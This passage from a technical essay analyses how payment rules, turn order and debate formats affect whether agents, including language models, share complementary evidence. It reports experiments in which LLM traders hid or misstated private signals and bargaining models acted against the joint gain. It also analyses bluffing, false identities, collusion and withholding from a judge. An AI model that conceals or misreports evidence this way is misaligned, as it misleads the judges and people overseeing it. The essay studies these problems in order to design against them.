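| Are at least two signals yes? (one) | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.500 | Nearly 100% |
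| Are all three yes? (one) | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.250 | Nearly 100% if one was no, 73% if all were yes |
| Are exactly two yes? (two) | 0.204 | 0.750 | 0 | 50% |

The first two questions therefore give traders a reason to wait. None of the set-ups includes plain substitutes as a comparison, and the harder ones also require traders to reason more about what the others know, so differences between the set-ups can't be attributed to complementarity alone.

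Galanis varied the agents' objective while holding the evidence fixed. He told traders in half the markets to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and told those in the other half to maximise their total payoff over all rounds and to consider how a trade would affect other traders' beliefs. In markets that allowed public comments, another model judged whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it.

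The instruction made no measurable difference to these comments. But traders did hold back, averaging 83.5 words in their private notes and 40 in their public comments. They were most guarded in round 1, and the odds that a comment hid or misstated the signal were 39 to 49 percent lower in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

The models did not time disclosure to suit their own remaining turns. They also opened up in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the trader whose turn it was would trade again in round 9. The first two traders were hardly more open on their own last turns, when disclosure could no longer hurt them. Galanis concludes that the models were reacting to the possible market lengths listed in their instructions, not planning ahead. The pattern might also have something to do with the third trader's position, since that trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

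The models could have gained from good timing, but they did not exploit this incentive well. The third trader made an average profit of about £20, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100, although the difference between the second and third is only marginally significant in the most cautious analysis.

That may not last, because the analysis of comments covers eight models that Galanis ran in January 2026, several of them small or already old. In April, Galanis tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 576 more markets. On the easier questions, these newer models reached the right price more often than the earlier ones. On the hardest questions, they did so 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for the earlier models. When the newer models failed, they tended to stay near 50 percent, whereas the earlier models had often been confidently wrong.

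Newer models also change their tactics when they learn something they can use against the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told ten models to maximise their own gains in trade, bargaining and auctions, and varied how much each agent knew about the others' preferences or costs. Two copies of GPT-6 Sol trading goods achieved 97.7 percent of the possible joint gain when each knew only how the other ranked the goods, but 90.8 percent when each knew the other's exact valuations. Claude Sonnet 5 instead improved with the exact valuations, from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. In auctions, full information cut Claude Opus 5.5's result from 94.6 to 64.1 percent, because sellers asked for more than buyers offered and profitable deals fell through.

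In the trading game, several models with full information made more counteroffers that raised their own gain and lowered the total. This is strategic behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test whether agents withhold complementary evidence. It varies the information while keeping the incentives fixed, and the agents' information is about what goods are worth to them, not part of the answer to a common question. The result does suggest that showing every agent everything to remove the motive to wait may also give agents with opposed interests new ways to act on those interests.

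### Debates in front of a judge

A series of debate experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested access to evidence by letting both debaters read a story that the judge could not. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrank when judges could also read the story, which suggests that some of it came from debaters supplying quotations.

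The 2026 studies mostly remove even that advantage. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, without giving them any special source. Each human judge read one exchange. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). Results for AI judges were mixed. When not prompted about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The debaters knew more than the judges, so the study shows that debate can pass on knowledge, but it did not test debaters who each know a different part of the evidence.

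Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the case in panels. When the judges were similar, members who began in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of an incorrect minority adopted the right one. The judges had all read the same debate, so they were failing to resist persuasion rather than failing to pool private facts. In diverse panels, members of an incorrect minority were the ones who switched more often.

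Elasky and colleagues gave judges the full problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's score for sorting right answers from wrong ones by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three pairings of models, and made no clear difference in two others. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its points instead of accepting them on its word. The design hides no evidence from the judge, so it tests checking ability. If only the critic could see a crucial file, the judge could not check claims about it or notice that the critic had left something out.

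Liu and colleagues returned to judges who had not read the source. In their detective-story debates, the researchers altered one side's style, for example by adding jargon or flawed reasoning, which moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average applies only to those selected cases.

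Debaters in that study also could not save a decisive fact for the end, because the researchers chose each side's opening facts in advance and barred new evidence from the rebuttals. The shift in verdicts therefore reflects how the debaters argued and doesn't show how much they might have gained by choosing and timing the facts themselves.

### The experiment still missing for language models

No published study appears to have repeated Jian and Sami's comparison using language models as participants. The 2025 market-making experiment didn't make this comparison, since neither of its agents had private evidence. A test could use the Alice-Bob-Alice game, with the 60/40 pair as evidence in one condition and the two 80 percent reports on a fair coin in the other.

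The experimenter has to change how the facts are related, not just the question, because independent facts stay complements under the log score.

To separate strategy from poor pooling, the test would also need a second payment rule, an equal share of a team score. A small chance that the exchange ends after any turn, say 10 percent, would give a team a reason to speak at once without removing the gain from waiting under the market rule. The predictions for Alice's first disclosure are then:

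| Evidence | Paid for improving the forecast | Equal share of a team score |
|---|---|---|
| Two 80% reports | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
| 60/40 pair | Turn 3 | Turn 1 |

If Alice waits only in the lower left cell, the combination of payment and evidence causes her to wait. If she also keeps quiet about her half of the 60/40 pair when the team shares the score, she probably doesn't see why a nearly useless bit is worth mentioning. The failures on HiddenBench make this second outcome quite likely.

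If the exchange is certain to continue to the end, Alice gains 0.943 bits by waiting with the 60/40 pair, but only 0.096 bits by speaking early with the two reports. The payments in the second condition should therefore also be made about ten times larger, which would make the two incentives similar in size. The researchers should also vary the number of turns and which model goes first, so that they don't mistake a habit tied to a particular round, like the one in Galanis's markets, for a plan.

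The models should play both before and after training on the payment rule. A model that has only been given the rules may disclose early because it fails to infer that waiting earns more. Training that rewards its total earnings could still teach it to wait.

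## Payments and timing that make early disclosure worthwhile

Under a market scoring rule, the first half of the 60/40 pair earns 0.028 bits and the second earns 0.971. A designer who wants Alice to speak early can try to narrow that gap, make waiting riskier, or pay for evidence regardless of when it arrives.

### Changing the score

Every proper scoring rule has a curve that gives the score an honest forecaster expects at each belief. A small change in belief is worth more where the curve bends more sharply. Chen and Waggoner advise designers to put the sharpest bend near the starting forecast and let the curve straighten farther away. Early evidence usually moves the forecast through the region near the start, so this design raises its value relative to later evidence.

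The extreme version of the score has a corner at the starting forecast and straight lines on either side, which makes it equivalent to a bet. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.9, and the judge can get two reports that are each 80 percent accurate. The judge can buy or sell, for 0.90, a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is yes. After one report, the judge should buy if it says "yes" and sell if it says "no". A second report that agrees doesn't change this choice, and one that disagrees returns the forecast to 90 percent, where buying and selling are equally good. The first report is worth 0.108 and the second adds nothing, so the reports, which were complements under the quadratic score, are substitutes under this one.

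It has also removed the second reviewer's reward for checking, and a forecast of 91 percent now scores the same as a forecast of 100 percent. Mixing in a little of the quadratic score would reduce both problems.

The same approach doesn't rescue the 60/40 pair. With the corner at 48 percent, the first bit is worth 0.096 and the second 0.403. The second bit is still worth 4.2 times as much as the first, compared with 35 times under the log score, and no proper scoring rule can do better:

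1. Adding a straight line to the curve doesn't change what any evidence is worth, so we can assume that the curve touches zero at 48 percent and never goes below it.
2. The curve of a proper scoring rule never bends downwards. A forecast of 40 percent lies one sixth of the way from 48 to 0, so the curve's height there is at most one sixth of its height at 0. Likewise, its height at 60 percent is at most 12/52 of its height at 100.
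3. The first bit is worth 0.6 times the height at 40 percent plus 0.4 times the height at 60. Both bits together are worth 0.52 times the height at 0 plus 0.48 times the height at 100. With the limits from step 2, the first bit can earn at most 19 percent of what the two are worth together.

Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that for some kinds of evidence, no decision problem produces diminishing value. By contrast, some bet can make almost any evidence complementary. A poorly chosen score can therefore create an incentive to wait, and choosing the score carefully can't always remove it. Chen and Waggoner leave open which kinds of evidence a designer can always turn into substitutes.

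The tightness of the limit depends on the evidence. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, the first bit could earn up to 49 percent of the total by the same calculation. Alice would then gain so little by waiting that even a small risk of an early end could be enough for her to speak.

### Shrinking later payments

Chen and colleagues propose discounting payments more heavily on later turns. With a discount factor of *d* per turn, a payment on turn 3 is multiplied by *d*². In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, Alice earns 0.028 bits by speaking first and *d*² × 0.971 bits by passing, so on average she prefers to speak first only if *d* is below about 0.17. Since she knows her own bit, the exact threshold is 0.16 if it is 1 and 0.18 if it is 0.

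The paper's convergence proof uses a second convention, which applies the discount once per round of two turns and puts the threshold at about 0.03. Under either convention, Alice will speak on her first turn only if the discount reduces a gain on her second turn to about 3 percent of its normal value or less.

A discount this steep penalises honest late contributions too. With *d* at 0.17, Bob earns only 0.165 bits for completing the answer. A reviewer who thinks of a useful check only after hearing a colleague's finding would have little reason to carry it out.

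Discounting may also fail to stop bluffing. If Bob trusts Alice's forecasts, the log score gives her an infinite reward for correcting him after a bluff, and no discount can offset that. Under the quadratic score, any *d* below 0.2 makes honesty better for her than either bluffing or passing.

Chen and colleagues show that milder discounts still help eventually. They measure how far the public forecast is from the one the agents could make together, using the expected gap in log score. Call this gap D₀ at the start and Dₙ after *n* turns. In every equilibrium of the two-agent game with independent signals:

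Dₙ ≤ D₀ × (1 + C)^(−n log δ / (4 log C))

Here δ is the discount per round, and C measures how complementary the evidence is. C is the sum of what each agent's evidence is worth alone, divided by what all the evidence is worth together. The formula uses the lowest value C takes during play.

The gap shrinks exponentially, but the guarantee is very weak for the 60/40 pair, which starts with C at 0.056. Even if C never fell below that, a discount of 0.9 per round would guarantee only that the gap halves about every 1,400 turns. A discount of 0.5 would guarantee a halving every 210 turns. The gap could shrink much faster in actual play, since this is an upper bound, but a judge with time for six turns can't rely on that.

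Discounting does no harm when signals are independent given the answer, because agents already report honestly on their first turn and smaller later payments strengthen their reason to do so.

### One turn each

An agent with a single turn at a fixed time can't gain by waiting. But under a market scoring rule, Alice still earns only 0.028 bits if she goes first, so she won't open her file if doing so costs her the equivalent of 0.1 bits.

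Drawing the order at random helps if the agents do their work before the draw. Each then expects to earn 0.499 bits, the average of going first and going second. If the draw comes before the work, the agent who has to go first still has almost no reason to do the work. If agents can choose when to use their only turn, they again wait for each other.

### Sealed reports

Sealed simultaneous reports prevent Alice from using Bob's evidence before she submits her own. The reports need to contain evidence, not just forecasts, or Alice and Bob could reach the same false consensus as in the example with two fair coins.

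With sealed reports, the judge loses any discovery that one report would have prompted. For example, a code reviewer might look into where user names come from only after hearing about the missing length check. A second, open round would allow such discoveries, but it can also restore the incentive to wait. If the open round rewards improvements to the forecast, Alice does best to leave her bit out of her sealed report, read Bob's report, and then complete the answer.

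Seeing a colleague's report can also make people less willing to change their minds. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two experts who want to look competent. They submit sealed first reports, receive new evidence and then revise. An expert who hears that a colleague agreed may stick to the first answer even when the new evidence contradicts it. Under the paper's conditions, the most accurate policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements, so hearing nothing hints at disagreement. In one example, this gives about three more correct decisions per thousand than revealing everything. Both experts have evidence about the same fact, so the result shows how revealing reports can reduce accuracy but does not address the pooling of complementary evidence.

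### Random endings

A risk that the exchange will end early gives Alice little reason to speak first. With the 60/40 pair, the risk has to be about 97 percent before she prefers to do so.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) also uses a random ending, but to pay agents without knowing the true outcome. Each agent reports once, and the market ends with a fixed probability after each report. The last few agents receive a flat fee. Each earlier agent is paid for how much its forecast improved on the previous one, measured against the final forecast. The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the agent making it has seen all the earlier forecasts.

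Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this market if signals are independent given the answer and enough agents take part. The 60/40 pair doesn't meet the first condition, and honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose Alice reports, Bob follows, and the market ends. If Bob trusts her, he takes a forecast of 60 percent to mean that she holds a 0. He then says that the bits differ whenever he holds a 1, which is 60 percent of the time. Her forecast looks accurate even if she holds a 1, because his mistaken answer supports it. Claiming a 0 earns her 0.042 bits and claiming a 1 earns 0.019, so she claims a 0 whatever she holds. Requiring her to show the bit would solve this.

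The question-and-answer forum studied by Jain and colleagues also ends unpredictably, but users with complementary answers wait until the last round if the best answer wins all the points.

The researchers also analysed other ways to divide the points. One is to share them in proportion to the value each answer added. With the 60/40 pair, Alice would get half the points if both users answered at once, but 94.5 percent on average if she let Bob answer first. Another is to split the points equally among everyone who answered before the question closed. Alice then gets 50 percent on average by answering at the same time as Bob and 48.6 percent by answering after him, so she answers immediately.

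Equal splitting works because a late answer earns no more than an early one, but it gives no extra reward for a better answer. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule meeting three conditions they consider reasonable can make immediate answers the only equilibrium for all complements and all substitutes. One condition is that the rule treats all users alike.

### Paying for contribution whatever the order

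Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, removes the order of reports from the problem. Agents hand over their evidence directly and simultaneously, and the scheme works out what the forecast would be with any subset of it. Once the truth is known, the scheme can pay each agent in several ways:

- for the forecast its own evidence would support, compared with the starting forecast
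- for the difference between the forecast with everyone's evidence and the forecast with everyone's except its own, known as leave-one-out
- for its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have reported, known as the Shapley value
- for the accuracy of the group's forecast, with every agent receiving the same amount

Here is what each rule would pay in bits, with the last one scaled so that the agents split a single team score:

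| Payment rule | 60/40 pair: each agent | 60/40 pair: total | Two 80% reports: each agent | Two 80% reports: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.556 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.971 | 1.942 | 0.182 | 0.364 |
| Shapley value | 0.499 | 0.999 | 0.230 | 0.460 |
| Equal team share | 0.499 | 0.999 | 0.230 | 0.460 |

The pair is worth 0.999 bits to the judge, and the two reports are worth 0.460. Leave-one-out pays nearly twice what the pair is worth, because removing either bit destroys almost all of its value. It pays too little for substitutes, and two agents who bring the same decisive fact earn nothing.

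Conitzer shows that leave-one-out is nevertheless the only rule with two appealing properties. First, an agent who is the only one to report earns the full improvement it made. Second, an agent who reports two facts earns the same total as if it had been paid for them one at a time, with the first already known when the second arrived.

### When full disclosure is the best choice

Suppose the evidence is verifiable. Let R be what the others disclose and S the part of her evidence A that she discloses. If she receives a fixed share *k* of the team score, her expected payment is:

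k × V(S, R)

Extra information never lowers the expected score of a judge who uses it correctly, so V(A, R) is at least as large as V(S, R). Full disclosure is therefore best for Alice whatever the others disclose, and it makes no difference whether the evidence consists of complements or substitutes. Leave-one-out only subtracts V(R), which she can't affect if the reports are sealed. With two agents, the Shapley value pays her:

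½ × [V(S) − V(∅)] + ½ × [V(S, R) − V(R)]

Both V(S) and V(S, R) are highest when she discloses everything, so the conclusion is the same.

If only the final forecast counts, an equal share of the team's score gives Alice the same payment whether she discloses on turn 1 or turn 3, so it doesn't make her disclose early in an open exchange. A small chance that the exchange ends after each turn gives her a reason to disclose sooner. If that chance is 10 percent and the judge's last forecast determines the score, waiting until turn 3 lowers the team's score by 0.09 bits on average, and Alice bears half of that loss.

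Sealing the reports matters more for the Shapley value than for the other two rules. Suppose Alice and Bob report on the same fair coin toss, and Alice's report is right 70 percent of the time and Bob's 90 percent. Alice's report says tails, and she has already seen that Bob's says heads. She now thinks the coin probably landed heads, so she expects her report would mislead a judge who had no other evidence. Half of her Shapley payment depends on how her report would affect such a judge, so disclosing it lowers her expected payment by 0.21 bits. Under leave-one-out, disclosure would raise her expected payment by 0.07 bits, because her report corrects the judge's excessive confidence in Bob's. Conitzer makes a general distinction between rules under which honesty is best even for an agent who knows everyone else's evidence, such as leave-one-out and team payment, and rules under which it is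 best only on average, such as the Shapley value.

### Effort and free-riding

An agent that shares a team score may leave the work to others. Conitzer notes that an agent that reports nothing receives the same group reward as one that reports a lot.

Complementary evidence reduces this problem, because Bob's bit is nearly useless without Alice's. Suppose each file costs the same number of bits of reward to open, and Alice expects Bob to open his. She opens hers if the cost is below 0.485 bits under an equal team share, 0.499 under the Shapley value or 0.971 under leave-one-out. Opening both files is worth the total cost only if each costs less than 0.499 bits. The Shapley value therefore leads Alice to the right decision, and the equal share has nearly the right threshold. Leave-one-out could lead both agents to spend 0.9 bits each on evidence worth 0.999 bits in total.

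Free-riding is worse with substitutes. If Bob provides one of the two 80 percent reports, Alice's report adds 0.182 bits, but an equal split pays her only half of that, or 0.091 bits. She would skip a check that cost her 0.1 bits, even though it would add more than it cost.

Complements create a coordination problem instead. If Alice expects Bob to leave his file closed, opening hers earns her at most 0.028 bits under any of these three rules. When opening a file costs more than that, it is also an equilibrium for neither agent to open one. A designer could avoid this outcome by paying part of the cost directly, or by assigning the files and checking that the agents opened them.

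### False identities and collusion

Leave-one-out can also reward an agent for fraudulently posing as two. An agent that holds both bits of the 60/40 pair earns 0.999 bits if it reports them together, but 1.942 bits if it can report each under a different name.

An agent could even manufacture complementary evidence. Suppose a single fact settles a question with even odds, so it is worth 1 bit. The agent could encrypt the fact, then submit the scrambled text under one false identity and the key under another. Neither is useful alone, so the scheme would pay 1 bit for each. If the agent split the fact into ten pieces, all of them necessary, the scheme would pay 10 bits for the same fact.

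The Shapley value doesn't reward this trick when no one else has evidence, because its payments always add up to the value of all the evidence together. Equal sharing does, since each extra identity collects a share. Copies of an AI model are easy to create, so both leave-one-out payments and equal sharing would need a fixed list of participants.

Real agents can also collude. Under leave-one-out, if Carol holds a copy of Alice's bit, each of them earns nothing when both report. If Carol keeps quiet, Alice earns 0.971 bits and can share this with Carol in exchange for her silence. The judge loses nothing if Alice's copy is correct, but if it contains an error, the judge doesn't have Carol's copy to check it against.

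### Learning the truth and the missing forecasts

All of these contribution payments require scoring reports against the truth. If finding the truth is expensive, a designer could investigate one case in twenty and multiply the payments in those cases by twenty. This would keep the average incentive the same, provided that agents can't predict which cases will be investigated. If nobody can find the truth, payments have to be based on other agents' reports, and such payments don't reward an agent for disclosing one half of the evidence when the two halves are independent.

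Contribution payments also depend on forecasts that the judge never made. To pay Alice by leave-one-out, the designer needs to know what the judge would have forecast without her evidence. A person can't forget the evidence on request, but a language model can judge the case again from a transcript that omits it. With ten agents, leave-one-out needs 11 forecasts and the exact Shapley value needs 1,024, although the Shapley value can be estimated from a random sample of agent orderings. Errors in these forecasts cause errors in the payments.

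Conitzer found it hard to imagine a scheme that accepted arbitrary statements in ordinary language, and suggested dividing the work between two groups. Information agents state what they know, and probability agents, who are good at forecasting, revise the forecast after each statement. Each information agent earns the amount by which its statement improved the forecast. Language models could now do either job. But in Conitzer's worked-out version, payments depend on the order in which information agents speak, so with the 60/40 pair the second speaker again gets 97 percent of the money. Dividing the work this way but setting payments by the Shapley value would remove the second speaker's advantage.

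### Paying for persuading later forecasters

An agent that has already posted its forecast may gain nothing by explaining it. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, in *Deliberative Information Markets for Small Groups*, proposes to change this by making each forecaster's payment depend on whether later forecasters agree. Let p₀ be the forecast before yours, p₁ your own, and m the public forecast at a set time afterwards, perhaps a week. You earn:

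|p₀ − m| − |p₁ − m|

A forecaster profits if the public forecast ends up closer to theirs than to the previous one, so they have a reason to show evidence that will convince others. A short final market, scored against the truth, keeps the last forecasters honest.

In a small version of Abramowicz's model, the forecast starts at 0, and you post 10. The next forecaster's own estimate is 4. If you don't show that your estimate is precise, the next forecaster gives both estimates equal weight and posts 7. That is 7 away from the starting forecast and 3 away from yours, so you earn 7 − 3 = 4 points. If you show that your estimate is precise, it gets twice the weight, the new forecast is 8, and you earn 8 − 2 = 6 points.

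The formula doesn't suit yes-or-no questions because it can reward exaggeration. Suppose Alice holds a 1 from the 60/40 pair and expects Bob to settle the question before the payment date. She believes there is a 40 percent chance that the bits differ, but she earns most by posting 0 percent. A proper scoring rule would remove this incentive.

However, it would not make her half of the evidence valuable. If the payment date comes before Bob speaks, she earns very little because her bit has moved the public forecast by only 8 or 12 percentage points. If it comes after he speaks, he still gets most of the credit for completing the answer. With two fair coins, the first disclosure doesn't change the forecast and earns nothing. The scheme rewards evidence for persuading people, so it gives little reward for evidence that is unpersuasive until the other half is disclosed.

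Hanson objected in *Deliberation in Prediction Markets* that the benefit comes from making people cash out soon after their first trade and never trade again, which would also work in an ordinary market. He added that the rule works only if each trader receives only one package of information and traders can't team up or exchange information privately. In the 60/40 pair, Alice must also be unable to choose when to make her only trade, or she will wait for Bob.

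In a reply, *Deliberative Prediction Markets*, Abramowicz accepted that a trader with two packages of information might release one, profit from it, and then release the other. But he argued that if the two cancelled out, a trader in an ordinary market might release neither. That is a fair defence if the process runs to the end, but a judge who stopped between the two releases would have seen only the misleading half and would be worse off than if the trader had released nothing.

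Persuasive falsehoods can also pay if they survive until the payment date. Abramowicz acknowledged this risk and called for experiments to test the design.

### Letting the buyer inspect facts together

A market for information can value two complementary pieces properly if the buyer considers them together. But a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and has little reason to pay after seeing it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the offers and decide which to buy on the buyer's behalf.

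Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend this into a recursive market. Before choosing among the offers, the model can buy further information to help it evaluate them, and it can evaluate that information the same way, down to a fixed depth. It can also buy any set of offers. If both bits of the 60/40 pair are for sale, it can value them together at 0.999 bits, even though either bit alone is worth only 0.028.

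The buyer has to keep what it learns. In one of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, a buyer must choose between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One offer contains the information that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. A third, bought to help evaluate these, contains the information that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used this last fact only to choose among the other offers and then discarded it, it would choose rice, but by keeping the fact it can choose boiled legumes, the best option. They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer would expect to do at least as well with their method as with any other in which each decision uses only information bought to support it.

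The sellers still have to offer both halves at the same time and agree implicitly on how to divide the money. If each asks 0.45 bits for its half of the 60/40 pair, the buyer takes both, but if each asks 0.6, the buyer takes neither, because the pair costs more than it is worth and one half alone is nearly useless. A seller who expects the other to ask very little can hold out for as much as 0.971 bits.

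A different scheme, proposed for training AI models, has copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, add information in turn. After each contribution, the evaluator records the decision it would make. When no copy has anything more worth adding, the evaluator uses everything it has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. The payment for each contribution is that estimated improvement minus the contribution's cost.

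Judging in hindsight discourages the selective disclosure described earlier, in which one fact raises a forecast from 10 to 40 percent and a second lowers it to 20. The first fact looked worth 0.45 bits on arrival. Judged from the final forecast of 20 percent, it is worth −0.07 bits and the second fact is worth 0.13. If one copy revealed only the first fact, another copy would therefore have a reason to reveal the second.

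Hindsight doesn't help with the first half of the 60/40 pair, because the payment still depends on how much the decision improved when each bit arrived, as it does under a market scoring rule. The scheme avoids the problem only because every copy knows both bits, so the first copy can reveal them together and earn the full 0.999. If the bits came from separate sources, the second contributor would again have the advantage.

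Even with shared knowledge, a copy may withhold a true fact if defending it costs too much. In another example, one fact correctly shows that option 1 is better than option 0. A second fact, which costs little to provide, appears to refute the first. A third restores the original conclusion but costs 100 times as much to provide as the right decision is worth. The first copy expects the refutation and knows that nobody will provide the third fact to answer it, so it says nothing and the evaluator chooses option 0.

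## Access to evidence, questioning and cross-examination

A designer can also reduce withholding without changing the payments, by changing which agents hold the evidence or what questions they must answer. The simplest remedy is to give every agent all the evidence, because agents who are paid for improving a forecast will each try to report first when they hold the same evidence.

### Sharing everything or copying one piece

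Sharing all the evidence works in any turn order. Copying a single piece takes less effort and sometimes works too. Suppose Carol gets a copy of Alice's bit, the agents show their bits instead of only posting forecasts, and the turns run Alice, Carol, Bob, then repeat. All three would prefer to speak after the other bit has been shown. But Alice and Carol hold the same bit, so only one of them can earn anything for it. Backward induction from the last turn shows that each prefers to take a score of 0.028 bits now rather than lose even that to the other. Alice therefore shows her bit on turn 1, and Bob completes the answer on turn 3.

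This depends on Carol having a turn before Bob speaks. If the order is Alice, Bob, Alice, Carol, Alice can wait for Bob and complete the answer before Carol moves.

In a debate, a copy helps only if it goes to a debater who wants to show it. Suppose Alice argues that the bits differ, Bob argues that they match, and each has two turns. The judge rules for the more likely answer and infers nothing from silence. The error rates are then:

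| Alice can show | Bob can show | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Her own bit | His own bit | 24% |
| Her own bit | Both bits | 24% |
| Both bits | His own bit | 16% |
| Both bits | Both bits | 0% |

If Alice has both bits, she can prove that they differ whenever they do. But when both are 0, she can show Bob's 0 instead of her own, which leaves Bob with no second 0 to show in response.

The last row is an example of Kovařík and Carey's result that a debate reaches the truth when either debater alone can reveal every relevant fact. To use this result, the judge must either know roughly how many facts matter or keep listening until neither debater has anything to add, because stopping one turn too early can leave the judge no wiser than before.

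Experiments that give both debaters the source text, such as those in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), cannot test whether shared access reduces withholding, because they have no condition in which the debaters read different texts.

### What shared access costs

Agents who read the same material tend to make the same mistakes. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tested this with forecasting agents who each held some private evidence. Giving every agent all the evidence reduced performance more than any other change tested, even though the prompt, the discussion format and the method of combining forecasts stayed the same. It was also the only change whose effect was clearly distinguishable from zero. With the randomness in the models' word choice turned off, agents with different evidence still kept 72 percent of their usual disagreement in the first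 round.

The forecasting result seems to contradict the HiddenBench results, where a single agent with all the facts did far better than a group that had to pool them. The difference is probably that forecasters often read several noisy indicators of the same outcome, which are substitutes, while the HiddenBench tasks depend on facts that are useful only together. In the forecasting study, performance hardly changed with the proportion of shared evidence until the agents shared all of it. A designer might therefore give every agent the facts that look complementary and divide the rest among them, but would first have to identify which facts are complementary.

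Access also doesn't guarantee knowledge, because a model can read only so much at once. Suppose ten files are together too long for one reviewer to read, two of them hold complementary facts, and each of two reviewers reads three files at random. Between them, the reviewers read both of the complementary files 24 percent of the time. In nearly half of those cases, each reviewer has read only one of the two, so the evidence is split again even though both reviewers had access to all ten files.

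Some files should not go to every agent. A patient may have agreed to let one specialist's system read their medical record, but not five other systems. In the code review, an agent that can read both the program and the network settings has everything it needs to exploit the flaw. Splitting access between two agents protects against this, but the judge then depends on both agents being willing to share.

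### Duties to disclose

If the evidence has to stay divided, the designer can require each agent to disclose its findings and fine any agent caught concealing them. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the gain from concealment. In the Alice-Bob-Alice market, Alice gains 1.28 bits by waiting when she holds a 0. If the designer checks one exchange in ten, the fine must exceed 12.8 bits, nearly thirteen times the total reward available for the pair.

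The designer also has to prove that Alice had the evidence when she stayed silent. Her own account can't prove this, but the system that gives her the files can record which ones she opened and when. Keeping such records also makes silence easier to interpret, because Bob can no longer pretend that he has no evidence.

If agents must disclose only the evidence they know about, they have a reason not to look for more. Suppose Alice has shown a 1 and the judge doesn't hold silence against Bob. Bob then wins without opening his file. Opening it can't help him, and if he finds a 0, he must disclose it and loses. The duty to disclose therefore has to include a duty to read the assigned files.

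A disclosure rule also has to specify what counts as evidence. A rule that asks for "anything relevant" works badly with complementary evidence, because each piece may look irrelevant on its own. A reviewer who doesn't report a missing length check can say, perhaps truthfully, that it seemed unimportant. Requiring every file read and every test result leaves less room for this excuse, but it can give the judge too much material to review. Fining agents for facts they honestly overlooked would also punish poor judgement as well as concealment.

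### A judge who asks for the missing piece

A direct question makes it harder for an agent to claim that a fact seemed unimportant. Whether the agent answers depends on why it withheld the fact. Once Alice has shown a 1 in the debate, Bob wants to show a 1 and hide a 0, so if the judge knows that he has a bit, refusing to answer reveals that it is a 0. Under a market scoring rule, Alice wants to wait whichever bit she holds. The judge therefore learns nothing about her bit from a refusal, and needs to penalize refusal to get an answer.

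The judge must also know what to ask and whom. A judge who has never considered where user names come from will not ask the reviewer who read the network settings. Kovařík and Carey list a judge who asks questions as a possible extension of their model, but do not analyse one.

A judge can choose questions badly even when it knows everything except the answers. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one bit, Carol has a report on whether the bits differ that is right 70 percent of the time, and the judge can ask two questions. If the judge always picks the question that is most informative by itself, it asks Carol first, because her report gives 0.119 bits of information and Alice's or Bob's bit alone gives only 0.028. After a second question to Alice or Bob, the judge has gained about 0.14 bits in total. Asking Alice and Bob instead would have gained 0.999. When evidence is complementary, the judge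 therefore has to plan its questions as a set.

Questions can also test how much evidence a side has. Heckett and Conitzer give the example of two economists debating the minimum wage before a politician. The economist with many more supporting historical examples has more flexibility in responding, and so can more easily meet a request for a particular kind of example. Such questions help less when a case rests on one indispensable fact.

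### Questioning an independent copy

A debater can tailor its answers to what its opponent has already said. Cross-examination, as debate theory uses the term, makes this harder. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as letting the debaters and the judge question independent copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another. With a language model, this can be as simple as running the same model without the earlier messages.

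Suppose Alice has shown her bit, and the judge trusts whatever Bob says about his. If Bob has seen Alice's bit, he claims to hold the same one and always wins, so the judge errs 48 percent of the time. If the judge instead asks a copy of Bob that hasn't seen Alice's bit, the copy does best by always claiming a 1, since Alice probably holds a 1. The judge then errs 40 percent of the time. The copy has the same private evidence and the same reason to win as Bob, so it can still lie, though it can't tailor the lie to Alice's bit.

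Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination mainly to check long computations. In the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out every step that leads to her answer.
2. Bob repeats the computation and points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and rules for Alice if the step is correct.

This is called doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater has to do little more than carry out the computation once, and the judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the computation is. The amount the judge reads also grows slowly with the computation's length. For example, deciding whether 1,025 bits contain an odd number of 1s takes 1,024 two-input steps, and flipping any bit changes the answer. With the method in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on judges' time,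 the judge reads only 13 bits, 10 to learn which step Bob disputes and 3 to check it.

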